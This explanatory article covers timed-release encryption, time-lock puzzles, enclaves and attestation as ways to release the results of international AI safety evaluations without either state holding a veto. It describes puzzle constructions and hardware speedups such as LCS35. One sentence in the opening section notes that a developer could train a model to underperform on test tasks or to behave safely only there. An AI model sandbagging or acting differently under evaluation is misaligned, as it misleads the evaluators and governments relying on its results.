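# Timed-release encryption and automatic disclosure of AI evaluation results

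## What problem is automatic release meant to solve?

Timed-release encryption is a group of methods for encrypting a message so that it becomes readable after a set delay, or on a set date, without further help from the sender. Timothy May, an engineer who wrote on the politics of cryptography, raised the idea in 1993. *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto* (Rivest, Shamir and Wagner, 1996) describes two ways to do it. The uses it proposes are mostly commercial or private, such as an auction bid that nobody can open before bidding closes, a series of mortgage payments that the lender can cash one month at a time, and a diary that stays sealed for fifty years.

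A newer use for these methods could be releasing the results of AI evaluations. Two states that distrust each other might agree to test an AI model that one of them has built, then disagree about whether anyone should see the result. Timed release would encrypt the result when the test ends, so that it could be decrypted after the agreed delay even if one state had changed its mind. The aim is to remove a *veto over release*, meaning one party's power to stop a finished result from reaching the other party or the public.

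Rival states have a reason to want such tests. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that states may be unwilling to limit their own AI development if they cannot tell whether others are doing the same. One rule they consider would require developers to test how far each new frontier model widens access to weapons of mass destruction, and to deal with any unmanageable risk before deploying the model on a large scale. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues call the state that must show its compliance the Prover and the state that checks it the Verifier. Under some agreements, each state must be both.

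External evaluation is harder when the model's owner and the evaluator each need something the other wants to hide. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) call this the mutual privacy problem in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*. The owner mostly wants to protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behavior, which can cost tens of millions of dollars to produce and which a thief could misuse. The evaluator wants to protect the test questions, because a developer that has seen them can train on them, making the score a poor measure of what the model can do elsewhere. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) adds that a developer could train its model to underperform on exactly those tasks, or to behave safely only there. If the test concerns weapons, the questions may also be dangerous in themselves.

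### State A, State B and day 90

Suppose State A has built a powerful model, and State B has written a secret test of whether the model can help someone make a biological weapon. A is the *developer* and B is the *evaluator*. A will not let the weights leave the country, so the test runs on a machine in A's data centre, which makes A the *host* as well. The two governments agree that the test will run on day 0 and the result will become readable on day 90. The delay gives both governments time to check the records of the run and prepare for either result, and neither can exploit the result before the other has it.

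Encryption solves part of the problem by turning a message into a ciphertext, a string of apparently random symbols that only the holder of the right key can turn back into the message. Whoever controls the key controls access to the message, so keeping a long message secret only requires keeping a short key secret. The *sealed result* is the encrypted evaluation result that both states hold while they wait for day 90.

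The test runs in an *enclave*, a hardware-protected area of a computer designed to keep the machine's operator from reading or changing its contents. A's weights and B's questions arrive encrypted, and the program decrypts them only inside the enclave.

B still has to know that the machine in A's building is running the agreed program, not a doctored copy that leaks the questions. The two states rely on *attestation*, a signed statement from the hardware identifying the program running in the enclave. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), the hardware computes and signs a short fingerprint of the software it started. An outsider compares the fingerprint with those of software already known to be sound, then checks the signature against the chip vendor's public key. When the test finishes, the audit program outputs a single aggregate result, and another attestation ties that result to the fingerprints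 of the specific model and test. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) similarly has both parties check the attestation before the weights and the secret prompts go into the enclave.

Parts of this already exist. In 2024 OpenMined, which builds privacy software, ran a trial with the UK AI Safety Institute and the AI company Anthropic using the enclave features of NVIDIA's H100 chips (*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*). The trial used GPT-2 and biology questions from a public dataset, so neither side risked exposing a real secret. Google DeepMind (2026) reported a pilot on its proprietary Gemini model in which the evaluator could not see the weights and the test data stayed private. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes this pilot as the first of its kind, though OpenMined also wrote the software.

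These were tests among willing partners. The known limits of enclaves include the need to trust the chip's manufacturer and weak protection against sophisticated physical attack, both listed in FAR.AI's report *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026). These limits matter more when the host is a rival government.

An enclave protects the two states' inputs. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* aims for each party to learn nothing from the other except the final result of the evaluation, but that doesn't settle who controls the result. A can test its own model at any time, so it will often have a fair idea of the score before B does, and would probably use a veto if the result was bad. B may also have a motive to block release, since a clean result would embarrass it if it had spent a year telling other governments that A's model was dangerous.

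### Four chances to hold the result back

A state that wants to keep the result from coming out can act at four points, and they call for quite different remedies.

1. *Refusing the test.* A never loads the weights, or B never supplies the questions. There is no result to lock, and the remedy has to be political. Baker and colleagues note that other states could presume a violation from such a refusal, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation, and that an agreement could make the refusal a procedural violation in its own right.

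2. *Stopping it midway.* A runs the machine and can cut the power. It can also blame an accident. Pinkas, in *Fair Secure Two-Party Computation*, describes the same trick in protocols between two computers, where a party that quits early can pass the break off as a harmless communication fault. Sometimes the parties design the interruption in. According to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025), the organisers of the 2024 trial wanted each party to be able to approve or deny every necessary computation. Between partners this is a sensible precaution, but between rivals it amounts to a veto for each. That evaluation took less than two hours once the model and data were in place; a test of a far larger model could take longer and leave more time for second thoughts.

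3. *Blocking the output.* The test has finished and the result exists inside the enclave, but it has to leave over A's cables, and A can unplug them. B is left with nothing, not even a ciphertext.

4. *Refusing the opening.* Both states hold the sealed result. Day 90 arrives, and A will not supply the key, or insists that nobody may open or publish what B already has on its own disks.

A time lock helps only when B already has the ciphertext and A refuses to release the key, because it gets the key to B without A's consent. It can't help if the test never ran or stopped halfway, or if A never sent the message. It might even make those failures slightly more likely, since a nervous government that knows it can't veto disclosure on day 90 has more reason to pull out on day 0.

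Still, the last veto seems the most valuable one to remove, because a state that holds the key can read the score before deciding whether the agreement still suits it. If a state refuses or interrupts the test, it does so before there is a score, and the other side can see it.

### Why a sealed envelope is not enough

A standard cryptographic tool that seems suited to this problem is the *commitment*, a published value that fixes a message without revealing it. Boneh and Naor's *Timed Commitments* describes an ordinary commitment as having two phases. In the commit phase, the sender becomes bound to a value, and the receiver learns nothing about it. In the reveal phase, the sender discloses the value, and the receiver can check that it is the one the sender committed to.

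Suppose A learns the score on day 0 and gives B a commitment to it. If the score was 70 out of 100, A cannot convincingly claim on day 90 that it was 20. But A can refuse to reveal the score, and B cannot recover it alone, because a good commitment hides its contents until the sender reveals them.

Plain encryption runs into the same trouble, as a look at who might keep the key makes clear:

- If A keeps the key, A can refuse to hand it over.
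- If B keeps it, B can read the result on day 0 and there is no delay.
- If each state keeps half and opening takes both halves, either can block the release.
- If they destroy the key, nobody ever reads anything.

B needs the key on day 90, not before, and without A's help.

Cleve (1986) showed in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips* that a two-party protocol cannot in general guarantee that either both sides get the output or neither does. Timed release avoids this limit by adding an assumption, either about how fast the parties can compute or about third parties who hold keys.

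Complete fairness is impossible in general, but it is possible for some functions. Cleve proved his theorem for coin tossing, where a party can bias the outcome by quitting at the right moment, and for two decades cryptographers took it to rule out nearly everything of interest. *Complete Fairness in Secure Two-Party Computation* (Gordon, Hazay and colleagues, 2008) then gave fully fair protocols for several functions, including the "millionaires' problem" of finding out which of two numbers is larger. The protocol for the millionaires' problem is impractical for A and B because the number of rounds grows in proportion to the number of possible inputs, which is far too many when one of the inputs is a large AI model.

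The added assumptions can be quite specific. *How to Incentivize Data-Driven Collaboration Among Competing Parties* (2016) uses time-lock puzzles to let competitors learn their outputs one after another, and has to assume that their computing power differs by at most a logarithmic factor. *Efficient and Secure Multi-Party Computation with Faulty Majority and Complete Fairness* (2004) avoids the impossibility result by letting the protocol depend on how long the adversary can compute. The "optimistic" protocols that Pinkas surveys instead use a third party, who takes part only if one side fails to deliver and then provides the missing output.

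### Three families of method

A *time-lock puzzle* is a computation whose answer is the key to the message. Its steps must be done one after another, so many machines finish hardly sooner than one. A *timed commitment* adds a third phase, *forced opening*, to a commitment. In this phase, the receiver recovers the message alone through a long computation if the sender refuses to reveal it. *Key escrow* leaves the key, or shares of it, with others who are to release it under agreed conditions. It often sets a *threshold*, the number of key holders who must act together before anyone can use the key.

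Rivest and colleagues recognized from the start that the time needed to solve a puzzle depends on the solver's hardware, and that outside key holders may prove untrustworthy. Timed commitments also depend on hardware, but in Boneh and Naor's scheme, a suspicious receiver has good evidence by the end of the commit phase that forced opening will work, without having to run it.

### Release to a rival, release to the public

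"Readable on day 90" leaves open who can read the result. An agreement may be meant to give it only to B. If the test shows that A's model gives real help with a biological weapon, A might accept that B's government should know, and both might prefer that terrorists not find out.

Releasing the result only to B requires a second layer of encryption. In public-key encryption, anyone can use B's public key to encrypt a message that only B's private key can decrypt. The enclave can encrypt the result under B's public key first and then apply the time lock. On day 90, everyone who holds the file can open the time lock, but only B can decrypt the result inside. A would want a second copy encrypted under its own key, because otherwise B could withhold a result that cleared A's model. To release the result to the public, the enclave applies only the time lock.

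Once B can read the result, though, encryption can't stop B from passing it on. Attestation would make such a leak unusually convincing, because anyone with the chip vendor's public key can check the signature on the result without trusting B. AI companies and the people who test their models already dispute what an outside evaluator may publish. A and B would have to settle this in their agreement, since the lock controls only when B can first read the score.

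## How does a time-lock puzzle keep a result closed for a set time?

A time-lock puzzle puts a long calculation between the reader and the key, so nobody has to hold the key until day 90 and then agree to release it. Timed release began with a proposal by May, which the online essay *Time-lock encryption* dates to an email of 10 February 1993. According to Mahmoody, Moran and Vadhan, in *Time-Lock Puzzles in the Random Oracle Model*, May planned to split the key among trusted agents, a form of key escrow. Rivest and colleagues refined that plan but also looked for a way to do without the agents.

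### Why not use a short key?

The simplest idea is to encrypt the result with a key short enough for B to find by trying every possible key. Rivest and colleagues credit this kind of puzzle to the cryptographer Ralph Merkle and explain why it makes a poor time lock.

If a computer tests S keys per second and the search should last T seconds on average, there must be about 2ST possible keys, because on average the search ends halfway through. If B's computer tests a million keys per second, a lock of ninety days (7,776,000 seconds) needs about 15.6 trillion possible keys, or a key roughly 44 bits long.

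B can open this lock early by buying more computers. Ninety machines, each searching its own share of the keys, would finish in about a day, and 9,000 machines in about a quarter of an hour. The opening time also depends on luck. A full search on one machine takes 180 days and the key could be anywhere in it, so B has a one in twenty chance of finding the key in the first nine days and an even chance of still searching on day 90. *Time-lock encryption* points out that locking the file with a hundred short keys instead of one would average out the luck, but B could still finish early by using more machines.

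### The 1996 construction

Rivest and colleagues built their puzzle on repeated squaring, in which each step starts from the answer to the one before. The notation x mod n means the remainder after dividing x by n, so 256 mod 253 is 3. The *maker* creates the puzzle and the *solver* opens it. For A and B, the maker would be the program inside the enclave. It works as follows:

1. The maker picks two large secret primes, p and q, and multiplies them to get n = pq. It also computes φ(n) = (p − 1)(q − 1).
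2. It sets t = TS, where T is the delay in seconds and S is now the number of squarings mod n that the solver can do per second.
3. It picks a random key K, too long for anyone to guess, and encrypts the message with it.
4. It picks a random number a between 1 and n, and hides the key by computing C_K = K + a^(2^t) mod n.
5. It publishes n, a, t, C_K and the encrypted message, and erases everything else.

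A solver can compute a^(2^t) by starting with a and squaring t times in a row. The solver can then subtract the result from C_K to recover K and decrypt the message.

The maker can't spend ninety days on the same computation, but it can take a shortcut because it knows φ(n). By Euler's theorem, a^φ(n) mod n is 1 whenever a and n have no common factor, so the maker can drop every whole multiple of φ(n) from the exponent. It computes e = 2^t mod φ(n), which is far smaller than 2^t, and then a^e mod n, which equals a^(2^t) mod n.

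Small numbers make this easier to follow. Let p = 11 and q = 23, so n = 253 and φ(n) = 10 × 22 = 220. Let a = 2 and t = 10. The solver has to do ten squarings in order:

| Squaring | Calculation | Remainder mod 253 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2² = 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 4² = 16 | 16 |
| 3 | 16² = 256 | 3 |
| 4 | 3² = 9 | 9 |
| 5 | 9² = 81 | 81 |
| 6 | 81² = 6,561 | 236 |
| 7 | 236² = 55,696 | 36 |
| 8 | 36² = 1,296 | 31 |
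| 9 | 31² = 961 | 202 |
| 10 | 202² = 40,804 | 71 |

The maker first divides the exponent, 2^10 = 1,024, by 220. The remainder is e = 144, so the maker needs to compute only 2^144 mod 253. Since 144 = 128 + 16, the maker can multiply 2^128 mod 253, which is 36, by 2^16 mod 253, which is 9. The product is 324, and 324 mod 253 is 71.

If the key is K = 100, the maker publishes C_K = 100 + 71 = 171. The solver subtracts 71 from 171 to recover the key.

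In this toy case the shortcut saves almost no work, since the maker still needs seven squarings and a multiplication. It saves more as t grows, because the solver's work grows in proportion to t while e stays below φ(n). If n is 2,048 bits long and B's machine does a million squarings per second, a ninety-day puzzle takes about 7.8 trillion squarings to solve. The maker needs at most roughly 4,000 multiplications, which would take the same machine a few milliseconds.

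The toy puzzle has another weakness that a real one must avoid, a short cycle. Its twenty-first squaring gives 4 again, and the same twenty remainders then repeat forever. A solver facing a million squarings could do twenty and work out the answer from the pattern. Rivest and colleagues note that the maker can choose p, q and a to rule out short cycles, though they expect large random primes to avoid them anyway.

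### What the lock depends on

The first requirement is that the solver can't factor n. Anyone who knows p and q can compute φ(n) and take the maker's shortcut. Anyone who knows φ(n) can also find p and q. With n = 253 and φ(n) = 220, a solver could compute p + q = 253 − 220 + 1 = 34, and the only two numbers with sum 34 and product 253 are 11 and 23. For an n of realistic size, no publicly known method lets an ordinary computer do the factoring in any useful time. A large enough quantum computer could, and Mahmoody and colleagues count this among the scheme's weaknesses. This matters less for an evaluation result than for a diary that must stay shut for fifty years, because an attacker who factors n after the result's release date gains nothing.

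The delay also depends on repeated squaring staying sequential. Rivest and colleagues knew of no way to spread much of the work over many machines, although a chip can do parts of a single squaring in parallel.

The maker must also erase p and q. In the 1996 paper, the maker is Alice, who locks away a message she wrote herself, so keeping the primes would mostly let her reopen something she already knows, but it would matter far more between A and B. Suppose A's engineers generated p and q and gave the enclave only n. B would have to do every squaring, while A could read the score within seconds of receiving the sealed result. A would then have ninety days to prepare its response, or find an excuse to leave the agreement, before B knew the score. If B had supplied n, B would have the same advantage.

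Neither state could prove to the other that it had deleted the primes, even by wiping a disk in front of inspectors, because a 1,024-bit prime has only about 300 digits and could have been copied onto a sheet of paper. It would be better for the enclave to generate the primes itself. Attestation then lets both states check that the program uses p and q once and never outputs them. The program also has to erase K and the final remainder, because either number (100 or 71 in the toy puzzle) opens the puzzle just as well as the primes do.

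This makes the lock depend on the enclave, but A and B already depend on it. An attacker who could read the enclave's memory during sealing could read the score directly and wouldn't need the primes. The program should still generate a fresh n for every evaluation, because if it reused one, anyone who learned the factors could open every result sealed under that n.

### Is squaring really sequential?

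Nobody has proved this assumption. *Optimization Modulo Integer Linear-Exponential Programs* (2025) calls it well established but states it as a conjecture, and uses it to argue that a quite different mathematical problem is hard.

An outright proof that any time-lock puzzle is secure is probably a long way off. Bitansky, Goldwasser and colleagues (2015) observe in *Time-Lock Puzzles from Randomized Encodings* that if such puzzles exist, some problems are manageable for one computer but can't be solved dramatically faster by any number of computers working together. Most complexity theorists believe that such problems exist, but nobody has proved it.

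The results so far are conditional and link a shortcut in squaring to a shortcut in factoring. In *On the Security of Time-Lock Puzzles and Timed Commitments*, Katz, Loss and Xu consider solvers that can produce new numbers mod n only by multiplying two numbers they already have or by taking the inverse of one. A solver can do any number of these operations in parallel, and together they count as one step.

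Each step can at most double the largest exponent reached so far, so a solver that takes fewer than t steps can't reach the exponent 2^t. If it still gets the right remainder, it must have used a different exponent, and the difference between the two exponents reveals the factors of n. In the toy puzzle, for example, the solver reaches 71 with the exponent 1,024 and the maker reaches it with 144. The difference is 880, which is four times φ(n), and a standard method can factor n from any multiple of φ(n). Under these rules, solving the puzzle in fewer than t steps is as hard as factoring n.

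A real attacker doesn't have to follow the model's rules, and could produce new numbers by adding two remainders or manipulating their digits. Katz and colleagues also show that their result depends on how strict the model is. If a solver has to account only for its final answer and not for every step, no such reduction to factoring is possible, unless factoring is easy anyway. Their proof also doesn't seem to extend to a solver that only tries to tell the right remainder from a random number ahead of time. That gap matters for secrecy because the remainder hides K, so a partial clue about the remainder may also be a partial clue about K.

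At about the same time, Rotem and Segev studied solvers that can add as well as multiply but can't see the digits of the numbers. They also linked generic speed-ups to factoring. Neither model contains the other, so the two results cover different kinds of shortcut. These results, and the fact that nobody has published a way around the squarings in nearly thirty years, make the assumption reasonable for a ninety-day secret, though it is still unproven.

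### Can a puzzle use something other than squaring?

Nearly every efficient time-lock scheme uses this assumption. Lai and Malavolta (2024) call it a "single point of failure", and a quantum computer would break it.

Hash functions are an obvious candidate for a replacement, but the maker would need ninety days to make a ninety-day puzzle with them. A hash function scrambles any input into a short output that nobody can predict without running it. The puzzle would feed each output back in as the next input, which leaves no evident way for either the solver or the maker to skip ahead.

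Mahmoody and colleagues proved that no design avoids this in the *random oracle model*, which treats the hash function as a perfectly random function that everyone can query. They counted only the queries, and showed that an attacker who can send many at once needs only about as many rounds as the maker needed queries, however long the honest solver takes.

In each round of one of their attacks, the attacker runs the honest solver's program, inventing answers for any hash outputs it hasn't yet learned, and records every query the program makes. It then sends all those queries to the real hash function at once and keeps the true answers for later rounds. An invented answer can make a run go wrong only if the puzzle's maker used the same query. Each time that happens, the attacker learns at least one more of the maker's queries, so it can happen in at most as many rounds as the maker had queries.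 If the maker used 1,000 queries, about 10,000 rounds bring the attacker's chance of success to within ten percentage points of the honest solver's. That holds even if the honest solver needs a trillion queries one after another, although the attacker would have to send up to a trillion in each round.

The proof does not rule out a weaker puzzle, in which the maker does as much work as the solver but in parallel. Mahmoody and colleagues construct one, and *Time-lock encryption* describes a similar design using chained hashes. The maker picks ninety random seeds and runs a one-day chain from each on ninety processors. The maker then encrypts the second seed with the end of the first chain, the third seed with the end of the second, and so on, and publishes the first seed and the encrypted ones. The solver has to run the chains in order, which takes ninety days. With 2,160 processors and one-hour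 chains, the maker would need only an hour.

Two governments could afford that. The key doesn't depend on the score, so the enclave could finish the chains before the test began. The chains use no secret primes, but the maker must still erase their seeds and ends.

The impossibility result applies to puzzles made of ordinary data. *Quantum Time-Lock Puzzles in the Quantum Random Oracle Model* (Ananth and Lin, 2026) avoids it by making the puzzle a quantum state. The maker needs one round of queries and the solver needs up to T rounds, where the maker sets T. This resolves a question that Mahmoody and colleagues had left open. A and B couldn't use such a puzzle soon, because each would have to receive a fragile quantum state and preserve it while solving.

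Bitansky and colleagues instead used *randomized encodings*, which let someone run a program and get its output while hiding everything else about the program. Their puzzle is an encoded program that idles for t steps and then prints the key.

The encoding hides the fact that the program is only idling, so a solver can't skip to the end. The proof compares the idle program with one that spends t steps deciding a truly sequential problem and then prints one of two keys, depending on the answer. To the solver, the encoding of this busy program looks the same as that of an idle program with the same output. A solver who could extract keys early from idle programs could therefore extract them early from busy ones, and so answer the sequential problem too fast. The construction needs only that some sequential problem exists, no matter which, and any time-lock puzzle needs that anyway.

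Bitansky and colleagues need *indistinguishability obfuscation*, a way of scrambling programs, to encode such a puzzle quickly however long the delay, and it is still far too slow for real use. They also give a version that needs only ordinary cryptographic tools, but its puzzles grow in size with t, so a puzzle with trillions of steps would be a file with trillions of parts.

Lattice problems, which concern regular grids of points in many dimensions, may offer something more practical. Cryptographers like them because no known quantum algorithm solves them efficiently. Lai and Malavolta proposed a sequential function built from a lattice-based hash. As *Time-Delayed Publicly Verifiable Quantum Computation for Classical Verifiers* (2026) explains, a puzzle made directly from this function would take the maker as many steps as the solver. In *Time-lock puzzles from lattices* (2024), Agrawal,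 Malavolta and Zhang gave a scheme that lets the maker do less work than the solver and is also meant to withstand quantum attackers. Its security requires a further assumption about learning with errors, a lattice problem, and it still needs a sequential function. The Lai–Malavolta function is only a candidate for that role. Its parameters must be chosen carefully, and it is not yet a tested substitute for squaring.

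### A puzzle tied to one chip

All these schemes fix the number of steps, so the time they take depends on the solver's hardware. In *Physical Time-Lock Puzzles*, Sayadi, Jin and colleagues (2026) therefore call them "step-lock" puzzles. They cite one that Rivest set in 1999 to last thirty-five years, which was solved fifteen years early. In their alternative, the solver must submit every guess to one particular chip that answers at a fixed speed.

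The chip contains a *physical unclonable function*, a circuit whose tiny manufacturing flaws determine how it responds to each input. The maker picks a secret number, hashes it into an input for the chip, and publishes the chip's response. The solver hashes 0, then 1, then 2, and runs each result through the same chip until a response matches the published one. The maker uses the chip once, but the solver may have to use it thousands of times. The attack on hash-based puzzles fails here because the chip can't process many inputs at once.

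A single round could end early by luck, so the puzzle strings together many rounds and derives the key from all the secret numbers. The chip's responses vary slightly from one reading to the next, so an error-correcting code repairs the occasional mistake. In the longest test, a puzzle of 6,000 rounds took about two minutes to make and seven days, three and a half hours to solve. The solver needed 38.5 million queries, within 2% of the prediction. That was a single run, but shorter tests with more runs also came close to their predicted averages.

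The scheme assumes that nobody can copy the chip, predict its responses in software, or open its case and make it answer faster. It doesn't rely on factoring or sequential squaring. The assumption that software can't predict the responses looks the weakest at present. Attackers have used machine learning to model many chips of this kind, and Sayadi and colleagues say that designing one immune to such attacks remains an open problem. They present their prototype only as a test of timing and error correction. Mathematically, it resembles a slower version of the XOR arbiter, a design on which four of the five researchers had published an attack in 2025.

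A and B must also decide who keeps the chip. Anyone with a computer can solve a squaring puzzle, but only the holder of the right chip can solve this one. If A holds the only chip, A can stop the release by destroying it. The enclave could make two puzzles that hide the same key, one for each of two chips, and send one chip to B. Each state would then have ninety days alone with a chip it had a strong reason to tamper with.

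## How closely does a puzzle's delay match the calendar?

The maker of a squaring puzzle has to guess how fast the solver's machine will be. The best-documented guess is the one Rivest made for LCS35, a 1999 puzzle designed to take thirty-five years to solve.

### The thirty-five-year puzzle

In April 1999, MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science filled a time capsule for its thirty-fifth birthday. The lab planned to open it thirty-five years later, or earlier if somebody solved Rivest's puzzle. Rivest explained in *Comments and observations about timelocks and verifiable delay functions* how he chose the number of squarings. He estimated that a computer of the day could do 3,000 a second in Java, or 94.6 billion a year. He then used a forecast from the semiconductor industry's roadmaps that chips would get 22% faster every year until 2012 and 7.5% faster every year after that.

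The forecast was that a computer in 2034 would be about 65 times as fast as one in 1999. The solver would compute without a break and, as ScienceBlogs' *The top 50 unsolved encrypted messages* (2017) explains, switch to a new computer every year. On those assumptions, thirty-five years of work came to about 80 trillion squarings. The thirty-five-year estimate depended almost entirely on the forecast, because a computer that stayed at its 1999 speed would have needed about 840 years.

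Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught programmer from Belgium, found the answer on 15 April 2019. His computation took three years and three months, according to Rivest's *LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle* (2019). MIT CSAIL's *Programmers solve MIT's 20-year-old cryptographic puzzle* reports that he used an Intel Core i7-6700, a processor found in home computers, and a standard software library for arithmetic on large numbers.

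The day after Fabrot emailed his answer, a second team, Cryptophage, wrote to Rivest. Cryptophage was a collaboration of companies, a Turkish university and the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum blockchain. It was running a new squaring method by Erdinç Öztürk on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user can reconfigure. The computation took two months and finished on 10 May.

The Register (2019) reported that the puzzle took 79,685,186,856,218 squarings. Three years and three months is about 103 million seconds, so Fabrot's processor averaged roughly 780,000 squarings a second. Two months is about 5.3 million seconds, so Cryptophage's chip averaged about 15 million a second, roughly twenty times as fast.

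Rivest's forecast of computing speed was far too low even for the slower machine. Fabrot must have started around the beginning of 2016, when the forecast implied about 53,000 squarings a second, and his processor was nearly fifteen times as fast. It did as much work in a day and a half as Rivest had expected in the whole first year. Rivest attributed the difference to advances in software as well as hardware. Some of the error probably came from basing the forecast on a speed in Java, which is slow for this sort of arithmetic.

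A ninety-day lock requires little forecasting of hardware speed. Even at 22% a year, chips get only about 5% faster in ninety days, and nobody could design and manufacture a new one in that time. The problem for A and B is the difference in speed between existing machines, which was a factor of twenty for two machines working on LCS35 in the spring of 2019.

### Ninety days on three machines

Custom chips might widen that gap considerably. Supranational, a hardware company in the Cryptophage team, planned a chip that would only square 2,048-bit numbers, the size used in LCS35. Supranational's unfinished *Evaluator ASIC Design* lists the chip's time per squaring as "2 ns?" (the question mark is in the original). A nanosecond (ns) is a billionth of a second. Fabrot's processor took about 1,290 ns per squaring, and Cryptophage's chip took about 66 ns. The last row and column below show what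 Supranational's chip would do if it worked as hoped.

| The maker sets the lock to last 90 days on | Fabrot's processor opens it in | Cryptophage's chip opens it in | A 2 ns chip would open it in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrot's processor | 90 days | 4.6 days | 3.4 hours |
| Cryptophage's chip | 4.8 years | 90 days | 2.7 days |
| A 2 ns chip | 159 years | 8.1 years | 90 days |

Suppose A and B set the puzzle's difficulty for an ordinary processor, but A has privately built something like Cryptophage's chip. A reads the score on day 5 and has eighty-five days to prepare while B is still squaring. B would get no warning, because A can solve the puzzle without contacting anyone. Rivest didn't know anyone was working on LCS35 until the solution arrived.

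A has gained an unfair head start, but B still gets the result on day 90, so A hasn't regained its veto. If the two states had set the lock for A's chip and B had only ordinary processors, B would wait almost five years, which for most purposes is as bad as a veto. So when they have to choose, it seems better to set the lock for the slower state's machine and accept that the faster state may read the result early.

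Rivest and colleagues were less worried about this in their 1996 paper. They thought the solving time was "reasonably controllable" because consumer hardware was within a small constant factor of what large intelligence organisations had. But a modest collaboration achieved a factor of twenty, which is not very small, using a chip that anyone could buy. A government that wanted to see its rival's evaluations early could spend far more.

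### Making the fast chip public

One remedy for the danger of secret hardware is to develop the fastest possible hardware in the open and give it to both sides. Blockchain developers have tried this for *verifiable delay functions*, which take many steps in a row to compute but produce an answer that anyone can check quickly. A blockchain can use one to generate random numbers that no participant can predict in time to cheat. A participant with a much faster chip could learn the numbers early, so Supranational's *About VDFs* suggests that an attacker should be no more than about ten times as fast as the general public.

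In August 2019 the Ethereum Foundation, Supranational and two other blockchain organisations launched a public contest to speed up repeated squaring on FPGAs. Supranational's *VDF FPGA Competition Round 1 Report* (2019) gives the results ten weeks later. The contestants started from a design based on Öztürk's method that squared a 1,024-bit number in 50 ns. The winner, Eric Pearson, cut that to 28.6 ns. These numbers were half as long as those in LCS35, so the times can't be compared directly with Cryptophage's 66 ns. A puzzle set to take ninety days on the starting design would have taken about fifty-one days on Pearson's.

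That is a large slip for ten weeks of part-time work by volunteers, and it suggests that the public record in 2019 was still well short of the fastest speed possible. The work was also hard, and only two of the five teams that submitted designs produced one that fully worked. Several had never tested theirs on the real hardware.

Custom chips are faster still. Supranational has built one for MinRoot, a delay function that works with numbers of about 255 bits, and *Analysis of MinRoot* (Leurent, Mennink and colleagues, 2023) reports that it takes about 0.9 ns per squaring. *Low-Latency ASIC Algorithms of Modular Squaring of Large Integers for VDF Evaluation* (Mert, Ozturk and Savas, 2020) presents circuits in which the number of logic gates a signal passes through grows only with the logarithm of the length of the number being squared, so each doubling of the length adds a fixed delay. Going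 from 255 bits to 2,048 takes three doublings, so a 2,048-bit squaring in a few nanoseconds looks plausible, though it has not yet been demonstrated.

Circuits of this kind already do as much of each squaring in parallel as their designers could manage. A state that started from a good public chip would struggle to secretly make it another twenty times faster, because most of the remaining improvements would have to come from faster transistors and shorter wires. But nobody can prove that a rival hasn't achieved a speedup of two or three times, which would affect A and B more than a blockchain.

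A blockchain can guard against a tenfold gap in chip speed by making the delay ten times as long as the window in which cheating would be profitable. But A and B need the result to open on day 90, neither earlier nor later. If they assume the fastest conceivable chip is ten times as fast as the public one and set the lock to take that chip 90 days, the public chip will take 900. If they set the lock to take the public chip 90 days, a rival with a chip ten times as fast can read the score on day 9, and one with a chip twice as fast can read it on day 45.

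They could also look for an operation that is hard to speed up with custom chips. Repeated squaring also seems to be sequential in mathematical structures called *class groups*, where each squaring involves divisions that are awkward to build in hardware. *Low-latency Hardware Architecture for VDF Evaluation in Class Groups* presents a chip design only 3.5 times as fast as well-written software on an advanced processor. At that ratio, a ninety-day lock would hold for nearly twenty-six days against the chip, compared with 4.6 days for LCS35's kind of squaring.

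The gap could still grow, because engineers have put much less effort into class groups than into ordinary squaring. A class group also normally has no secret shortcut, so the enclave itself would have to do ninety days of squaring to make the puzzle.

### The clock starts when the solver does

A puzzle opens only after somebody has done the computation, so its delay runs from when the work starts. Rivest and colleagues pointed out that a ten-year puzzle that nobody touches for five years opens about fifteen years after it was made. If B receives a result sealed in a 90-day puzzle on day 0 but spends twenty days getting a machine approved and installed, B reads the score on day 110. Even with identical chips, two states will read the result at different times if one starts before the other.

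The machine also has to keep running. A week without power delays the opening by a week. B can resume from where it stopped if it has saved the latest remainder (256 bytes for a 2,048-bit n) and the number of squarings done so far. It could copy both to another building every hour.

An unnoticed mistake does more damage, because one wrong squaring makes every later remainder wrong, and B might find out only on day 90, when the key fails to decrypt anything. B can limit the loss by running two machines side by side, comparing their remainders every hour or so, and going back to the last match if they differ.

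All this is practical for one result. But each result has its own n and needs its own run of squarings, so a treaty with fifty results still sealed would keep fifty machines busy in each country, or a hundred with the precaution. Rivest and colleagues thought puzzles best suited to delays of under a month or so because they take so much computing, and recommended trusted agents wherever the exact release time matters.

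Rivest published a second puzzle in May 2019 for a new time capsule. MIT CSAIL's *Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle, and Time Capsule of Innovations* says that it should take at least fifteen years to solve, until 2034. It needs 2^56 squarings (about 72 quadrillion), roughly 900 times as many as his first puzzle, LCS35, and its modulus n is 3,072 bits long. To finish in fifteen years, a solver would have to average about 150 million squarings a second, ten times Cryptophage's speed and on longer numbers.

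If nobody has solved the puzzle by September 2033, the laboratory's director will open the capsule anyway the following year, according to the instructions quoted in ScienceBlogs' *Ron Rivest publishes new time lock puzzle* (2019). A and B could similarly leave a copy of the key with outside holders as a backup, but they would have to trust those holders.

### How a delay function lost its guarantee

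The calculations so far assume that a solver has to do the steps one at a time. That assumption still holds for repeated squaring, but it failed for MinRoot, which had also looked safe.

The Ethereum Foundation first planned to use repeated squaring, which required an n whose factors nobody knew. It meant to have many participants generate n jointly, but an audit found an attack on the procedure. The Foundation then moved to MinRoot, which needs no secret factors. Herold, Kadianakis and colleagues explain in *Statement regarding the public report on the analysis of MinRoot* that MinRoot's designers also wanted a function that was simple to build in hardware, so that honest users could have chips about as fast as an attacker's.

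MinRoot takes the fifth root of a number modulo a fixed prime, mixes in a counter, and repeats this about a trillion times. The usual way to take each root is to raise the number to a very large fixed power, which needs about 254 squarings in a row. Checking a root only requires multiplying it by itself a few times. The designers claimed that even an attacker with 2^128 processors, more than anyone could build, could not halve the computing time.

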